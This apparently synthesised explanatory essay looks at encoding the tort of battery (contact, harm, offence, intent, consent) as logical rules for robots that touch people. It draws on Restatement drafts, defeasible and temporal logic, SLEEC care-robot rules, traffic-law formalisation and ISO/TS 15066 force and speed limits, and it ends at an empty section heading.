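# Encoding the law of harmful contact and consent as tests a robot can run

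## What the law of wrongful touching asks, and why a robot might use it

Battery is the common law's name for wrongful touching. The common law is the body of rules that judges in England, the United States and many other countries have built up case by case. A person commits battery by intentionally making contact with someone else if the contact is harmful or offensive and neither consent nor another legal justification covers it. A punch is battery, and so is an unwanted kiss, even if it causes no physical injury.

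Robots that lift patients, carry food through crowds or work next to people in a warehouse will sometimes touch those people, so their designers need a rule for which contacts to allow. Courts have worked on nearly the same problem for centuries. A designer could write each condition in the legal definition of wrongful touching as a predicate, a yes-or-no condition in a program such as "this movement will touch a person", for the robot's sensors and software to check before and during a movement. This uses the law only as a source of design rules and doesn't require treating the robot as a legal person.

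In the United States the usual reference is the Restatement of Torts, a set of numbered rules with commentary. The American Law Institute, a private association of judges, lawyers and professors, compiles it from court decisions. It does not bind judges, but they often follow it. In April 2026 the institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026) announced a new volume on battery, assault, false imprisonment, consent and self-defence, after more than 20 drafts since 2012. Much of the text it replaces had not changed since 1934. In *Restating the Intentional Torts to Persons*, Simons and Cardi (2018), the two professors in charge of the drafting, describe the work as bottom-up, meaning that they study what judges do and then look for the most persuasive justification. An engineer may find that appealing, since the rules come from real disputes over shoves and handshakes.

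### The elements of battery

Lawyers call each condition in the definition an element, and there is no battery unless every element is met. To apply an element, a lawyer matches a particular fact to a general category. In an example that Cooley Law School gives its students, one person "shoved" another. A lawyer recognises shoving as a kind of contact, which may satisfy the contact element. A robot would have to make the same step from a force reading or a camera image.

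**Contact** includes more than skin touching skin. In *Garratt v. Dailey*, a 1955 case from Washington State, a five-year-old boy moved a lawn chair from the spot where a woman was about to sit, and she fell and broke her hip, though he never touched her. The opinion, which St. Thomas University's *Orientation Materials August 2017 Case Reading* (2017) reprints for new law students, quotes the first Restatement's rule that an act may cause harmful contact directly or indirectly, so a fall to the ground can count. A robot could likewise cause harmful contact by pulling away a walking frame at the wrong moment, and a touch sensor in its gripper would detect nothing unusual.

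Either **harm or offence** is enough. Harm means bodily harm, such as a cut or a broken bone. Under a draft of the American Law Institute's new Restatement (2015), contact is offensive if it offends "a reasonable sense of personal dignity", which a jury usually judges by current social norms. Tapping someone on the shoulder to get their attention is not offensive, but tapping them on the buttocks for the same purpose is. A force sensor could hardly tell the two taps apart, so although force is a fair proxy (a measurable stand-in for a legal concept) for injury, it is a poor one for offence.

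**Lack of consent** depends on exactly what the other person agreed to. Someone who holds out a hand agrees to a handshake, but not to having the hand crushed. Consent need not be spoken. It may be actual, apparent or presumed, depending on what the person wants and what the other party can reasonably believe they want. A robot therefore needs to record which contact the consent covers, rather than just "consent: yes" against the person's name.

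In the law of battery, **intent** means acting for the purpose of causing a result or knowing with substantial certainty that it will follow. Suppose a subway passenger reaches out to tap a stranger on the shoulder, the train lurches, and his hand lands on her breast. Under the 2015 draft he should not be liable for offensive battery, because he intended a different type of contact. Courts disagree about whether the actor must also intend the harm or offence. *The Torts Restatement's Inchoate Definition* (2011) examines the older Restatement's ambiguous wording on this point.

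The elements overlap in practice, so a contact can be lawful for more than one reason. The American Law Institute gives the example of a man in a cinema who taps a stranger on the shoulder and politely asks him to switch off his phone. The tap is too slight to offend a reasonable person. The man also reasonably believes that the stranger accepts it, and perhaps the stranger does, if he has tapped people himself in the same situation. If one of a program's tests is too strict, this overlap helps because another test may still clear the tap. But if a test is too lenient and wrongly marks its element "absent", that alone clears the contact, even if every other test flagged it.

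### Tort, crime and defence

Battery is a tort, or civil wrong. The injured person sues, usually for money, and must show that her account is more likely true than not. In many places battery or assault is also a crime, which the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt before it can punish anyone. One shove can lead to both a lawsuit and a prosecution. Tort law is probably more useful to a designer, because civil courts and the commentary on them deal with taps, pranks and clumsy greetings that few prosecutors would take up.

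A person can commit battery without behaving especially badly. Simons and Cardi compare a practical joker who sprays a stranger with a water gun and a driver who exceeds the speed limit by 50 miles an hour, loses control and kills someone. The joker is liable for battery even if he was merely careless about how far the stranger's consent went. The driver behaved far worse, but he is liable only for negligence, the tort of causing harm through carelessness, because he did not mean to hit anybody. This matters for robots because most of their collisions with people will resemble the driver's case.

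A defence is a justification that can excuse a contact even when all the elements are present, and the defendant normally has to raise and prove it. Self-defence is a familiar example, and The ALI Adviser's *Torts* adds defence of others and a privilege to restrain. Consent is harder to classify. The same page calls it a privilege, but a draft that the American Law Institute prepared for its members in 2021 includes the absence of consent in the general definition of battery, which makes that absence an element.

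In a trial, that choice helps decide who loses when the evidence on consent is missing. If lack of consent is an element, the person suing has to prove it, so missing evidence favours the defendant. A robot programmed with the same rule would touch people unless it had evidence of a refusal. It would be prone to wrongful permission, the error of allowing a contact that the law forbids. If the robot instead touched no one without evidence of consent, it would fall into needless refusal and block contacts that the law allows, such as a hand on the arm of someone about to step in front of a forklift. Burdens of proof exist to settle lawsuits, so a designer can't simply use them to decide what a robot should do in the half second before a contact.

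### Why "do not harm humans" is too vague to program

The best-known rule for robots is Isaac Asimov's First Law, from a 1942 short story, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for the idea of "smart contracts" (agreements that software carries out), rejected Asimov's laws in 2006 as hopelessly subjective and beyond what a computer could calculate.

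He objects that the robot must first recognise harm when it has happened, and the word "harm" doesn't make clear whether it covers painful treatment such as an injection or stretching a stiff joint after surgery. The robot must then predict harm and work out which of its own movements would cause it. To follow the clause about inaction literally, it would also have to forecast what is about to happen to everybody within reach and search its possible actions for those that would prevent harm.

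The First Law's "harm" is also too narrow, because it doesn't cover contact that a person objects to but that does no injury. The American Law Institute notes that an actor who honestly believes a contact will greatly benefit someone must still get that person's consent. Patients may also refuse treatment that most people would accept. If a care robot washes a protesting man's face, it does him no injury and may even do him some good, but a human carer who did the same without a legal justification could be committing battery.

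Replacing Asimov's rule with the elements of battery lets the designer divide the problem. Sensors and geometry can largely determine whether an arm's planned path will meet a person, and for the remaining questions the designer can test a program against decided cases. The elements still include the vague word "harmful", and "offensive" may well be harder.

### Szabo's robots

Szabo proposed to build robot law on the old English law of trespass, from which the modern tort of battery descends. He saw the traditional trespasses as matters of surfaces, since trespass to land involves crossing the boundary of a plot and battery involves touching the skin, the clothes, or something closely attached to the body, such as a tool in the hand. Machines can detect the crossing of a surface, so he chose sensors for each wrong. Touch sensors on a robot's body would register a battery, and laser beams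 around a space would register a trespass on it. Detecting the taking of movable property would require radio tags or satellite positioning, and detecting assault, the credible threat of an imminent battery, would require radar, sonar or video with software to recognise the movement. He left both problems largely unsolved, but thought a hobbyist could probably prototype the rest with Lego robot kits and off-the-shelf parts.

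Szabo proposed replacing intent and harm altogether with inferences from physical evidence. A touch would count as battery only if the path leading to it was probably not accidental, and forcefully crossing a well-marked boundary would itself be good evidence of intent. He expected such rules to reach the right verdict in the vast majority of cases, but conceded that full automation would leave some injustice.

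Szabo allowed three defences against a claim of battery: consent, self-defence and other legal authorisation, the last for whatever would serve as police and courts. Express consent was easy, since robots could exchange it through a standard protocol that described the surface and the conditions for touching it. He admitted that he was unsure what implied consent would mean among robots, but suggested that bumping into one another in a crowded space was probably an example. He had already used the same bump to illustrate an accidental path, which is not battery. His scheme therefore covers this common, harmless contact twice, once as a missing element of battery and once as a defence.

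Szabo's system governed robots' dealings with one another. He imagined contests in which programmers would release their robots and then take no further part. Robots would be the only legal persons, and penalties would control their behaviour. For people, he wanted only better warnings at boundaries and better evidence when someone crossed them. Several of his simplifications depend on the robots-only setting. A robot's shell can signal that something has struck it, but human skin cannot send a robot that signal, so a robot near people has to predict the contact itself. Robots also do not bruise or take offence, so Szabo could leave out both harm and offence without much loss. But when a person is touched, a system that leaves out harm and offence cannot distinguish a pat on the back from a slap.

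### Design rule and liability rule

One reader of Szabo's proposal objected that courts work in hindsight, picking facts from a finished event and arranging them into a story that meets a legal test, while a robot needs instructions for something that has not happened yet. This serious objection points to two quite different uses of the same body of law.

An engineer can use the law of battery as a design rule for which contacts a robot should avoid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the term "legal alignment" for this kind of research, in which AI systems are designed to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. According to the paper, law can help specify which behaviour is desirable and steer a system towards it, as a supplement to other approaches to safety.

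As a liability rule, the law determines after an injury whether a maker or operator has to pay. That decision need not depend on the robot's own "intent". Passing the design test doesn't guarantee winning in court, because a company can be liable for a defective product even if the robot ran every check its designers gave it. A robot may also make a contact that its own rules forbid without anyone being able to recover damages.

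### Robots near people in 2026

Until recently, fences kept most industrial robots from touching people. On 15 September 2026, the American company Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work near people without a fence. Earlier Digits had to operate behind physical barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The new model uses sensors and AI software to detect people nearby, signals with lights and sounds before it moves, and stops or sits down if needed to avoid a collision. In November, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still described Digit 5 as under development.

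Agility Robotics' Digit 5 robot is designed to keep its distance from people. The company's *Built for the Real World* defines "cooperative safety" as operating in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. Because the robot is not meant to touch anyone, it doesn't need to judge whether a touch is welcome. The company adds that shops and homes will demand far more advanced technology and more evidence of safety. They will also include jobs that require touching people, such as helping someone out of a chair, and for those jobs a rule about contact has to replace the rule about distance.

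Agility's account also shows that stopping a robot can be dangerous. An earlier Digit relied on a safety controller outside its body, and the robot fell over when communication failed. The company later added an onboard safety computer that can intervene when the main control system makes a bad decision, and a controlled stop before the power cuts out. A program that vetoes wrongful contacts would need something similar, because a two-legged robot has to make controlled movements to stop without falling.

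Delivery robots already share pavements with the public. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that Starship Technologies began campus deliveries at George Mason University in 2019, expanded to 67 campuses, and is now shifting its American business elsewhere as newer competitors move in. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), which draws on court records, describes an Arizona lawsuit over one of Starship's robots. The suit alleges that on 22 September 2023 Trudy Perez, then 73 and working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University, let the robot cross in front of her and walked behind it, and that it suddenly reversed, struck her lower leg and knocked her down.

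The woman suing Starship says she suffered a spinal fracture, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The police officer at the scene recorded a cut on her arm. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* brought to light the police report, according to which a Starship employee also asked for her details so that he could offer insurance information and promo codes. Starship disputes liability and, according to Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026), blames her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party.

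The alleged event includes some elements of battery, namely a contact, a bodily injury and no sign of consent, but Perez does not claim that anybody meant to hit her. She is therefore suing for negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Arizona requires delivery companies to have a person monitoring each robot who can take control of it, and the complaint also names an unidentified remote operator, who allegedly either failed to intervene or steered the machine into her. If her account is right, a working check for "this movement will touch a person" could have stopped the robot without any need to test for harm or consent. But that check depends on the robot's perception, and a robot that fails to detect the woman behind it will pass every test in the law of battery and still reverse into her.

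A person bumped by a robot but not injured may have no legal claim worth bringing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a delivery robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into a pedestrian, who could not find out which government agency, if any, tracked such complaints. Negligence law offers little for contact that offends without injuring; Simons and Cardi list offensive battery among the torts that protect interests negligence law protects barely or not at all. Battery, in turn, requires an intent that is hard to find in a machine's mistake. The robot's designer can still list such a bump as a contact to avoid.

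## Writing the legal definition as a rule with exceptions

A programmer encoding the elements of battery first has to pick a legal system. Hildebrandt's *Legal Norm* describes a legal norm as an "if this then that" rule that always belongs to a particular jurisdiction and always ends in a legal effect, such as a punishment or a duty to pay. On her account, "don't hit another person" is only a moral obligation until a legal system attaches a consequence to hitting. A robot's designer keeps the norm's conditions and replaces the consequence with "do not make this movement".

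### Choosing the law

The conditions vary from country to country. Section 223 of Germany's criminal code, as translated in the *Excerpt from the German Criminal Code (StGB)* (2019), punishes anyone who "physically assaults or damages the health of another person". That wording has no condition for offensive contact. A robot that strokes a stranger's cheek against her will, without hurting her, might therefore pass a test based on § 223 but would probably fail one based on battery. Other German provisions cover insults and sexual harassment, so the designer would have to collect the missing conditions from several places. Consent also works differently. Under § 228, it does not excuse a bodily injury if the act offends common decency, so a program would need a predicate for common decency.

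Battery is a tort in both English and American law, but a designer using English law would have to collect its conditions from separate judgments. The American Restatement already collects them from American cases. The volume published in April 2026 has one chapter of definitions, one on consent and one on privileges such as self-defence, which is close to the layout a program needs. American courts have cited the Restatements of tort law more than 88,000 times, by the American Law Institute's count. The ALI Adviser describes the intentional torts as "more rule-like and more precise" than negligence, which relies on flexible standards of reasonableness.

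The Restatement is the most convenient starting point, but state courts differ. Moore (2012) reports in *Intent and Consent in the Tort of Battery* that the highest courts of Idaho and Colorado disagree about whether battery requires the actor to intend harm or offence as well as contact. A robot sold in both states would need either a setting for each state or the stricter rule everywhere.

### The tap on the shoulder

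Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital corridor sees a visitor drop her keys and taps her on the shoulder. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the Restatement's definition comes out roughly like this:

```
Battery = Contact ∧ Intent ∧ (Harmful ∨ Offensive)
          ∧ ¬Consent ∧ ¬Everyday ∧ ¬Privilege

Consent = Actual ∨ Apparent ∨ Presumed ∨ Emergency
```

"Everyday" stands for the everyday-contact exception, the rule that touching generally accepted in daily life is no battery even if nobody agreed to it. The second line follows § 12 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, a 2019 draft under which any one of the four categories is enough. For the tap, the robot would have to fill in something like this:

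| Predicate | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | true | the planned path ends at her shoulder |
| Intent | true | the robot selected the movement in order to touch her |
| Harmful | false | the force is far too small to injure |
| Offensive | false | a tap for attention is ordinary manners |
| Actual consent | unknown | only she knows whether she is willing |
| Apparent consent | doubtful | she has her back turned and has given no sign |
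| Presumed consent | probably true | nothing suggests she would refuse if asked |
| Emergency | false | lost keys threaten nobody |
| Everyday contact | true | people accept such taps in daily life |
| Privilege | false | no other justification applies |

The result is "no battery". Suppose she had told the robot ten minutes earlier not to touch her. Presumed consent becomes false, and the tap may be offensive. The everyday-contact exception might still apply, because the American Law Institute treats minor and clearly socially justifiable contact as lawful on grounds other than consent. A designer could reasonably make the robot stricter than the law here and have it call out to her instead of tapping her.

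The predicates need careful names. According to the same draft, courts use "implied consent" for unspoken willingness, apparent consent, emergency action and even a legal fiction that overrides an objection. A variable called `implied_consent` would therefore be true in situations that have almost nothing in common. Kenneth Simons, who led the drafting, also rejects the phrase, and in a July 2026 abstract that appears in LexBlog's *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law* (2026), he would abandon the fiction entirely. But he counts three sufficient categories where the draft has four, because he treats the emergency doctrine as a narrow kind of presumed consent. Experiments have found similar differences when separate people turn the same law into code.

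The formula is also less simple than it looks, because the single word "Offensive" stands for a judgment about several factors. Under the American Law Institute's 2015 draft, whether a contact is offensive depends on the relationship between the two people, the setting, the force and repetition of the contact, and the actor's motives.

### Why plain if-then rules break down

A warehouse robot sees a worker about to step in front of a forklift. One rule forbids touching him without consent, but the emergency doctrine makes an exception if the robot's belief that immediate action is necessary would be reasonable and the benefit outweighs the intrusion. This exception has its own exception, because the rescuer must have no reason to believe that the person would have refused the help (Geisinger, 2021, *Does Saying "Yes" Always Make It Right?*).

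If the programmer enters the first two rules as plain if-then statements, the program concludes that the contact is both forbidden and not forbidden. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could also derive that the robot may hit anyone. The programmer can repair the first rule by adding "and there is no emergency", as the formula for battery does, but must then revise and recheck old rules for each new exception. Classical logic also has no way to withdraw a conclusion when a new fact is added, whereas a lawyer will change her conclusion if she learns that the worker had refused rescue.

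Defeasible logic keeps the rules apart and ranks them:

```
r1:  Contact                      ⇒  Forbidden
r2:  Contact, Emergency           ⇒  ¬Forbidden
r3:  Contact, Emergency, Refused  ⇒  Forbidden
     r3 > r2 > r1
```

The arrow ⇒ means "normally leads to". The program accepts a conclusion if some applicable rule supports it and a higher-ranked applicable rule beats every rule against it. For the worker and the forklift, r1 and r2 apply, and r2 outranks r1, so the robot may pull him back. If he has refused to let the robot rescue him, r3 also applies and overrides r2. A lawyer can later add a ranked rule for self-defence without changing these three.

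Someone still has to choose the ranks, and small differences in wording can change what the robot does. If the worker said "don't touch me" over coffee, he almost certainly wasn't refusing to be saved from a forklift. A program that sets "Refused" to true because of that remark would leave him in the forklift's path, so the predicate has to record exactly what he refused.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, uses a boxing match to show why the intermediate result is worth keeping. In Stanford CIS's *Would a BDSM Sex Robot Violate Asimov's First Law of Robotics?*, he notes that neither boxer wants to be hit and that being hit hurts, so a punch looks like battery. No court would find battery, because the opponent consented by stepping into the ring. Calo distinguishes such an apparent violation from one that requires a remedy. Without this distinction, he adds, a robot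 could not drag an injured person out of a burning building, because moving her is painful.

Rule r1 alone produces the apparent violation, and the full set of ranked rules determines whether it is an actual wrong. I expect a designer would log both results.

 If the log shows "r1 forbids, r2 permits, fire detected", an engineer can check afterwards whether there was a fire.

### Duties and deadlines

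"Forbidden" has so far been an ordinary predicate. Deontic logic, the logic of duty, gives it a grammar of its own, with O for obliged, P for permitted and F for forbidden:

```
F(touch)  ≡  O(¬touch)  ≡  ¬P(touch)
```

Forbidding a touch means obliging the robot not to make it, which is the same as not permitting it. The operators separate what the robot ought to do from what it does, so "F(touch)" and "touch" can both be true without contradiction. Together they describe a violation, which a monitoring program needs to be able to record. Battery law consists mostly of prohibitions and permissions. It allows the robot to pull the worker back from the forklift, but a designer who wants to require this must find that duty elsewhere.

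Contact also takes time, and a person can change her mind halfway through. Temporal logic adds operators for "always" (□) and "at some point" (◇), which can carry a time limit. A rule for a withdrawn consent might read:

```
□ ( Withdrawn → ◇≤0.5s ¬Contact )
```

Whenever someone withdraws consent, there must be a moment within the next half second when the robot is not touching her. The engineer chooses the half second, since the law gives no figure. A robot could still comply by letting go for an instant and then gripping her again, so the rule needs a further clause. That clause must keep the robot off her only until she consents again, because a permanent ban would block contact she later invites.

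### When the robot does not know

A robot with no evidence about consent will act differently depending on whether its rule treats absence of consent as an element of battery or consent as a defence. Legal sources give a designer little help in choosing between them. Moore found that the Second Restatement of 1965 leaves consent out of its definition of battery and calls it a privilege, but requires in a comment that the person suing prove its absence. Many American casebooks nevertheless teach consent as a defence. According to Geisinger, the new Restatement's 2019 draft leaves judges to decide who must prove what.

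English courts usually treat absence of consent as an element, Canadian courts treat consent as a defence, and Australian decisions conflict. Fewer than half of American courts have considered the point, and most of those treat absence of consent as an element. But Geisinger found that none of them had weighed the main arguments. For example, an Idaho decision about a forced catheterisation cites an earlier Idaho case, which cites a well-known textbook, though neither case raised the question. Because such cases repeat the textbook's view, they don't give a designer independent support for either rule.

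Geisinger favours treating consent as a defence, because he thinks making a woman prove she did not agree protects her autonomy poorly. Moore thinks the burden of proof may matter in only a few battery cases. But it would matter constantly for a robot, which has no information about the wishes of most people it passes.

A programmer can settle the question by accident. In Prolog, a programming language based on logic, "not consent" normally succeeds whenever the program fails to prove consent. A programmer who copies "without consent" from the legal definition therefore gets a robot that treats every unknown as a refusal. The program behaves as if consent were a defence that the robot has to prove, even though the code appears to make lack of consent an element. To make it an element, the programmer would need a separate predicate, "has not consented", that is true only when there is positive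 evidence that the person did not consent.

Unlike a court, a robot can often ask before it touches someone, so it makes sense to give consent three values (yes, no and unknown) and to specify what the robot does when consent is unknown. The robot in the corridor, for example, can say "you dropped your keys". If the contact cannot wait, the robot has to apply the emergency rule.

### Rules for care robots

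Researchers have already built rules of this kind, called SLEEC rules (for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms), for care robots. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 so that lawyers, ethicists and other experts could write rules in ordinary language. Each rule has a default followed by a chain of exceptions. In their nursing-home example, a robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

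Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked out how to translate such sentences into classical logic. They started with "unless", which people tend to read as "if and only if not". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she misses it when she is in Rome, yet she might attend remotely. The sentence itself only guarantees that she attends if she is not in Rome. The words "in which case" then supply what happens otherwise. The curtain rule becomes:

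```
(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)
```

Here *a* means that the user asks, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. The duties are to open the curtains (*o*), not to open them (*n*) and to explain (*s*). The three cases never overlap, so the rule contains no contradiction. Classical logic is enough if the experts can list and order all the exceptions in advance. The ranked rules of defeasible logic are then a convenience for rule sets that keep changing.

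The translation has drawbacks. Since *o* and *n* are separate variables, the logic does not treat them as contradictory unless the programmer adds a rule that both cannot hold. The Prolog version also treats a user as undressed if the program has no record that she is dressed, so the curtains stay shut if the camera fails. If the programmer had used the predicate "undressed" instead, the same failure would open them.

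Troquard and colleagues also show that deciding whether a given duty follows from a set of these rules is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. This holds even if each condition and duty is a single variable or its negation. The problem can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows only moderately with the size of the input) if every condition is a negated variable and every duty a plain one, but Troquard and colleagues call such restrictions drastic. In practice, a short rule set is probably not hard to reason with, and once sensor readings establish which conditions hold, the robot mostly has to look up which case applies.

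*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on a humanoid robot that coaches diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. A separate program monitors the robot and changes its behaviour when one of nine rules requires it. In simulation and on a real robot, the program enforced the rules with negligible delay, and rules were easy to add or remove. But none of the robot's listed tasks involves touching a patient, so the study gives little evidence about how well sensors could supply the predicates for battery.

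One of the nine rules also shows a danger of chaining exceptions. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages her; if it has already done that, it asks how she is; and if the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. Each exception counts only when the earlier ones hold, so physical problems do not trigger the call to the nurse until the robot has tried encouragement. The team chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and left severe problems to the robot's basic program. In a rule about touching, "she said stop" would have to apply whether or not any other exception held.

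Separate rules can also conflict. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot that must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another rule bars it from calling for four minutes if a person lying on the floor does not assent. If the alarm sounds just after the refusal, the robot cannot obey both rules. An automatic checker found the conflict, and the paper suggests shortening the ban to one minute. A second tool checks the whole rule set for "insufficiency", which lets unwanted behaviour through, and "over-restrictiveness", which blocks behaviour the robot needs. For contact rules, these would correspond to permitting wrongful contact and refusing contact needlessly, and a designer could check for both before the robot meets anybody.

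Terms that describe a matter of degree, such as "highly distressed", remain a problem for all these methods. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) expresses SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A program could then record a touch as somewhat offensive. But the robot must eventually either move or hold still, and someone must choose the cutoff between the two.

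### Rules for automated vehicles

Researchers have made more progress encoding traffic law. According to *MakSafe* (2026), a framework for checking vehicles against safety rules, Rizaldi and Althoff formalised traffic rules so that people could hold automated vehicles to account. Rizaldi and colleagues then built a monitor and verified it in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. Others have encoded the rules for interstates and intersections in temporal logic. LawBreaker combines encoded traffic laws with fuzz testing, in which a program generates many varied situations to find ones that make the vehicle misbehave.

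Germany's rule on following distance shows how the encoding works. A driver must generally keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Basic physics turns this into an inequality:

```
d  >  v·t + v²/2b − w²/2c
```

The gap *d* to the vehicle ahead must exceed the distance the car covers during its reaction time *t* at speed *v*, plus its braking distance at deceleration *b*, minus the braking distance of that vehicle, which has speed *w* and deceleration *c*. A temporal logic formula then requires this inequality to hold whenever there is a vehicle ahead.

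*SanDRA* (2025) uses this rule to check driving decisions made by a language model. It adds the formal traffic rules to the specification of each action the model proposes, and a separate step verifies the result. The paper argues that putting the rules in the model's prompt instead would invite ambiguous interpretations and leave the reasoning implicit. *SanDRA*'s approach could also suit a robot that plans with a language model and touches people, if the predicates are reliable.

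The inequality omits the statute's qualifier "generally", and it depends on a reaction time and decelerations that the statute doesn't specify. If another driver cuts in, the car immediately breaks the rule even though the other driver caused the violation, so the programmer has to add a grace period. German traffic law also requires constant caution and mutual consideration, which have no such inequality, and "offensive" is much more like those duties than like a following distance.

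*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) converts traffic rules from ordinary language into Prolog in four stages. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner for situations in which a vehicle cannot obey every rule. The planner ranks the rules and breaks them as little as possible, without breaking a higher rule to satisfy a lower one. It uses signal temporal logic, which works directly on continuous measurements such as speed and distance. Other researchers have applied this logic to robots that hand objects to people. A contact rule could use it for force and duration, but someone would first have to turn consent and offence into signals.

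## Testing a contact for injury and for offence

Either harm or offence is enough for battery, so a robot needs a test for each. It can test for injury by comparing the force and pressure of a planned movement with published limits for the human body. To test for offence, it has to rely on facts about the situation, such as which part of the body it will touch and why, and on evidence of what contact people accept.

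### Force and pressure limits

The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It divides the body into 12 regions, such as the chest or the hands and fingers, and sets a maximum force for each. It also sets a maximum pressure for 29 smaller spots, because a force that is painless from a flat plate can hurt from a narrow edge.

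The force limits depend on whether the person can move away. If the robot pins a hand against a table, the contact is "quasi-static" and the lower limit applies. If the hand is free to recoil, the contact is "transient" and the limit is twice as high. The hand and the chest each have a limit of 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) when pinned and 280 newtons when free. The face has a limit of 65 newtons when pinned, and the specification gives no higher limit for a brief blow to the face, skull or forehead.

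The pressure limits are based on pain thresholds that researchers at the University of Mainz measured in 100 healthy adults. They pressed a flat probe, about 1.4 centimetres square with rounded edges, against each test spot on the body with slowly increasing force until the volunteer first reported pain. The specification sets the limit for each spot at the 75th percentile of the results, so about three-quarters of the measured thresholds were below the limit, and many people would feel some pain before a robot reached it. The force limits come instead from a review of 188 earlier sources and are meant to keep any injury less severe than a bruise.

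In 2025 ISO added the specification's rules and contact limits to the second part of the revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. That part covers complete installations. The revision also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because an arm that is safe with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver. For the same reason, a robot would have to update its limits each time it picked up a different object.

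### From a force limit to a speed limit

A force sensor measures a collision only once it has begun. To test a movement in advance, the robot has to convert the force limit into a speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 does this by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them:

```
1/μ   = 1/m_H + 1/m_R         m_R = M/2 + m_L
½·μ·v² = F² / 2k
v_max = F_max / √(μ·k)
```

Here *m_H* is the effective mass of the body part, meaning the mass that the robot has to push. The robot's effective mass, *m_R*, is its load (*m_L*) plus half the mass of its moving parts (*M*). The two combine into a "reduced mass", *μ*. The second line sets the energy of the approach at speed *v* equal to the energy that the body part, with stiffness *k*, absorbs when a force *F* compresses it. Solving for the speed gives the third line.

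Take an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a load of 2 kilograms, so that *m_R* is 12 kilograms. With the 2016 values, the results are:

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit, free to recoil | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness *k* | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass *m_H* | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass *μ* | 0.57 kg | 9.23 kg |
| Energy at the limit | 0.52 J | 1.57 J |
| Maximum speed | 1.35 m/s | 0.58 m/s |

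A chest is softer than a hand and can absorb three times as much energy, but the robot's arm has to approach it at less than half the speed because it has most of the body's weight behind it. A hand is light, so the arm knocks it aside. At 1 metre per second, this arm would pass the test for a hand but fail the test for a chest. If the robot cannot distinguish the two with its camera, the arm has to use the lower speed.

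These speeds assume a blunt contact. If the arm leads with a corner that touches only half a square centimetre of skin, the maximum speeds are lower. The pressure limit for the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre, or 240 for a transient contact. In a transient contact, the corner may therefore exert at most 120 newtons, and the maximum speed falls to 0.25 metres per second. For the back of the hand, it falls to about 0.92.

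The formula also assumes that the hand can recoil. For a hand lying on a table, the allowed speed can be roughly estimated by treating the hand's mass as unlimited and using the pinned limit of 140 newtons. This gives 0.15 metres per second, a ninth of the speed for a free hand, and the motors would also have to stop pushing at once. A robot therefore needs to recognise what is behind a body part as well as the body part itself.

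### What the limits leave out

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, so the limits may be too high for other people. A child has lighter limbs, and a robot arm moving at the height of an adult's chest may hit a child in the face. The measurements involved pressing straight down, but a robot that washes people often drags across their skin, which can tear if they are old.

The limits also don't cover sharp tools. Measurements with a blunt probe don't show when a scissor blade will cut, so a robot holding scissors needs a separate rule, such as never moving the point towards a person. Distinguishing a blow from a painful stretch that helps a patient recover also requires a different test.

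Falls may be the most serious omission. The specification allows a brief blow of 260 newtons to the lower leg, and a much weaker push could topple someone who is unsteady. In the Arizona lawsuit over a delivery robot, the alleged blow was to the lower leg, but the woman says she suffered a spinal fracture. A robot with legs can also fall onto somebody. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, including recent work on handling falls. It also found that researchers have been slow to take up the main safety standards.

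The legal meaning of harm differs from the engineering one too. Simons (2022), in *Justifying and Categorizing Tort Doctrines*, acknowledges that the tort of harmful battery has no minimum level of injury, so a small bruise is enough. But he thinks that someone who taps a stranger's shoulder to get their attention should not be liable, even if the tap unexpectedly injures the stranger. We therefore can't conclude that a contact was lawful just because its force was below the limit, or that it was battery just because it caused an injury.

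A designer can handle some of these gaps by letting the predicate "Harmful", like consent, take the value "unknown". The table has no limit for children, for example, so when the robot detects a child, the program should return "unknown" rather than apply an adult's limit and return "false". The robot could then keep its distance or ask a person to take over.

### A reasonable sense of personal dignity

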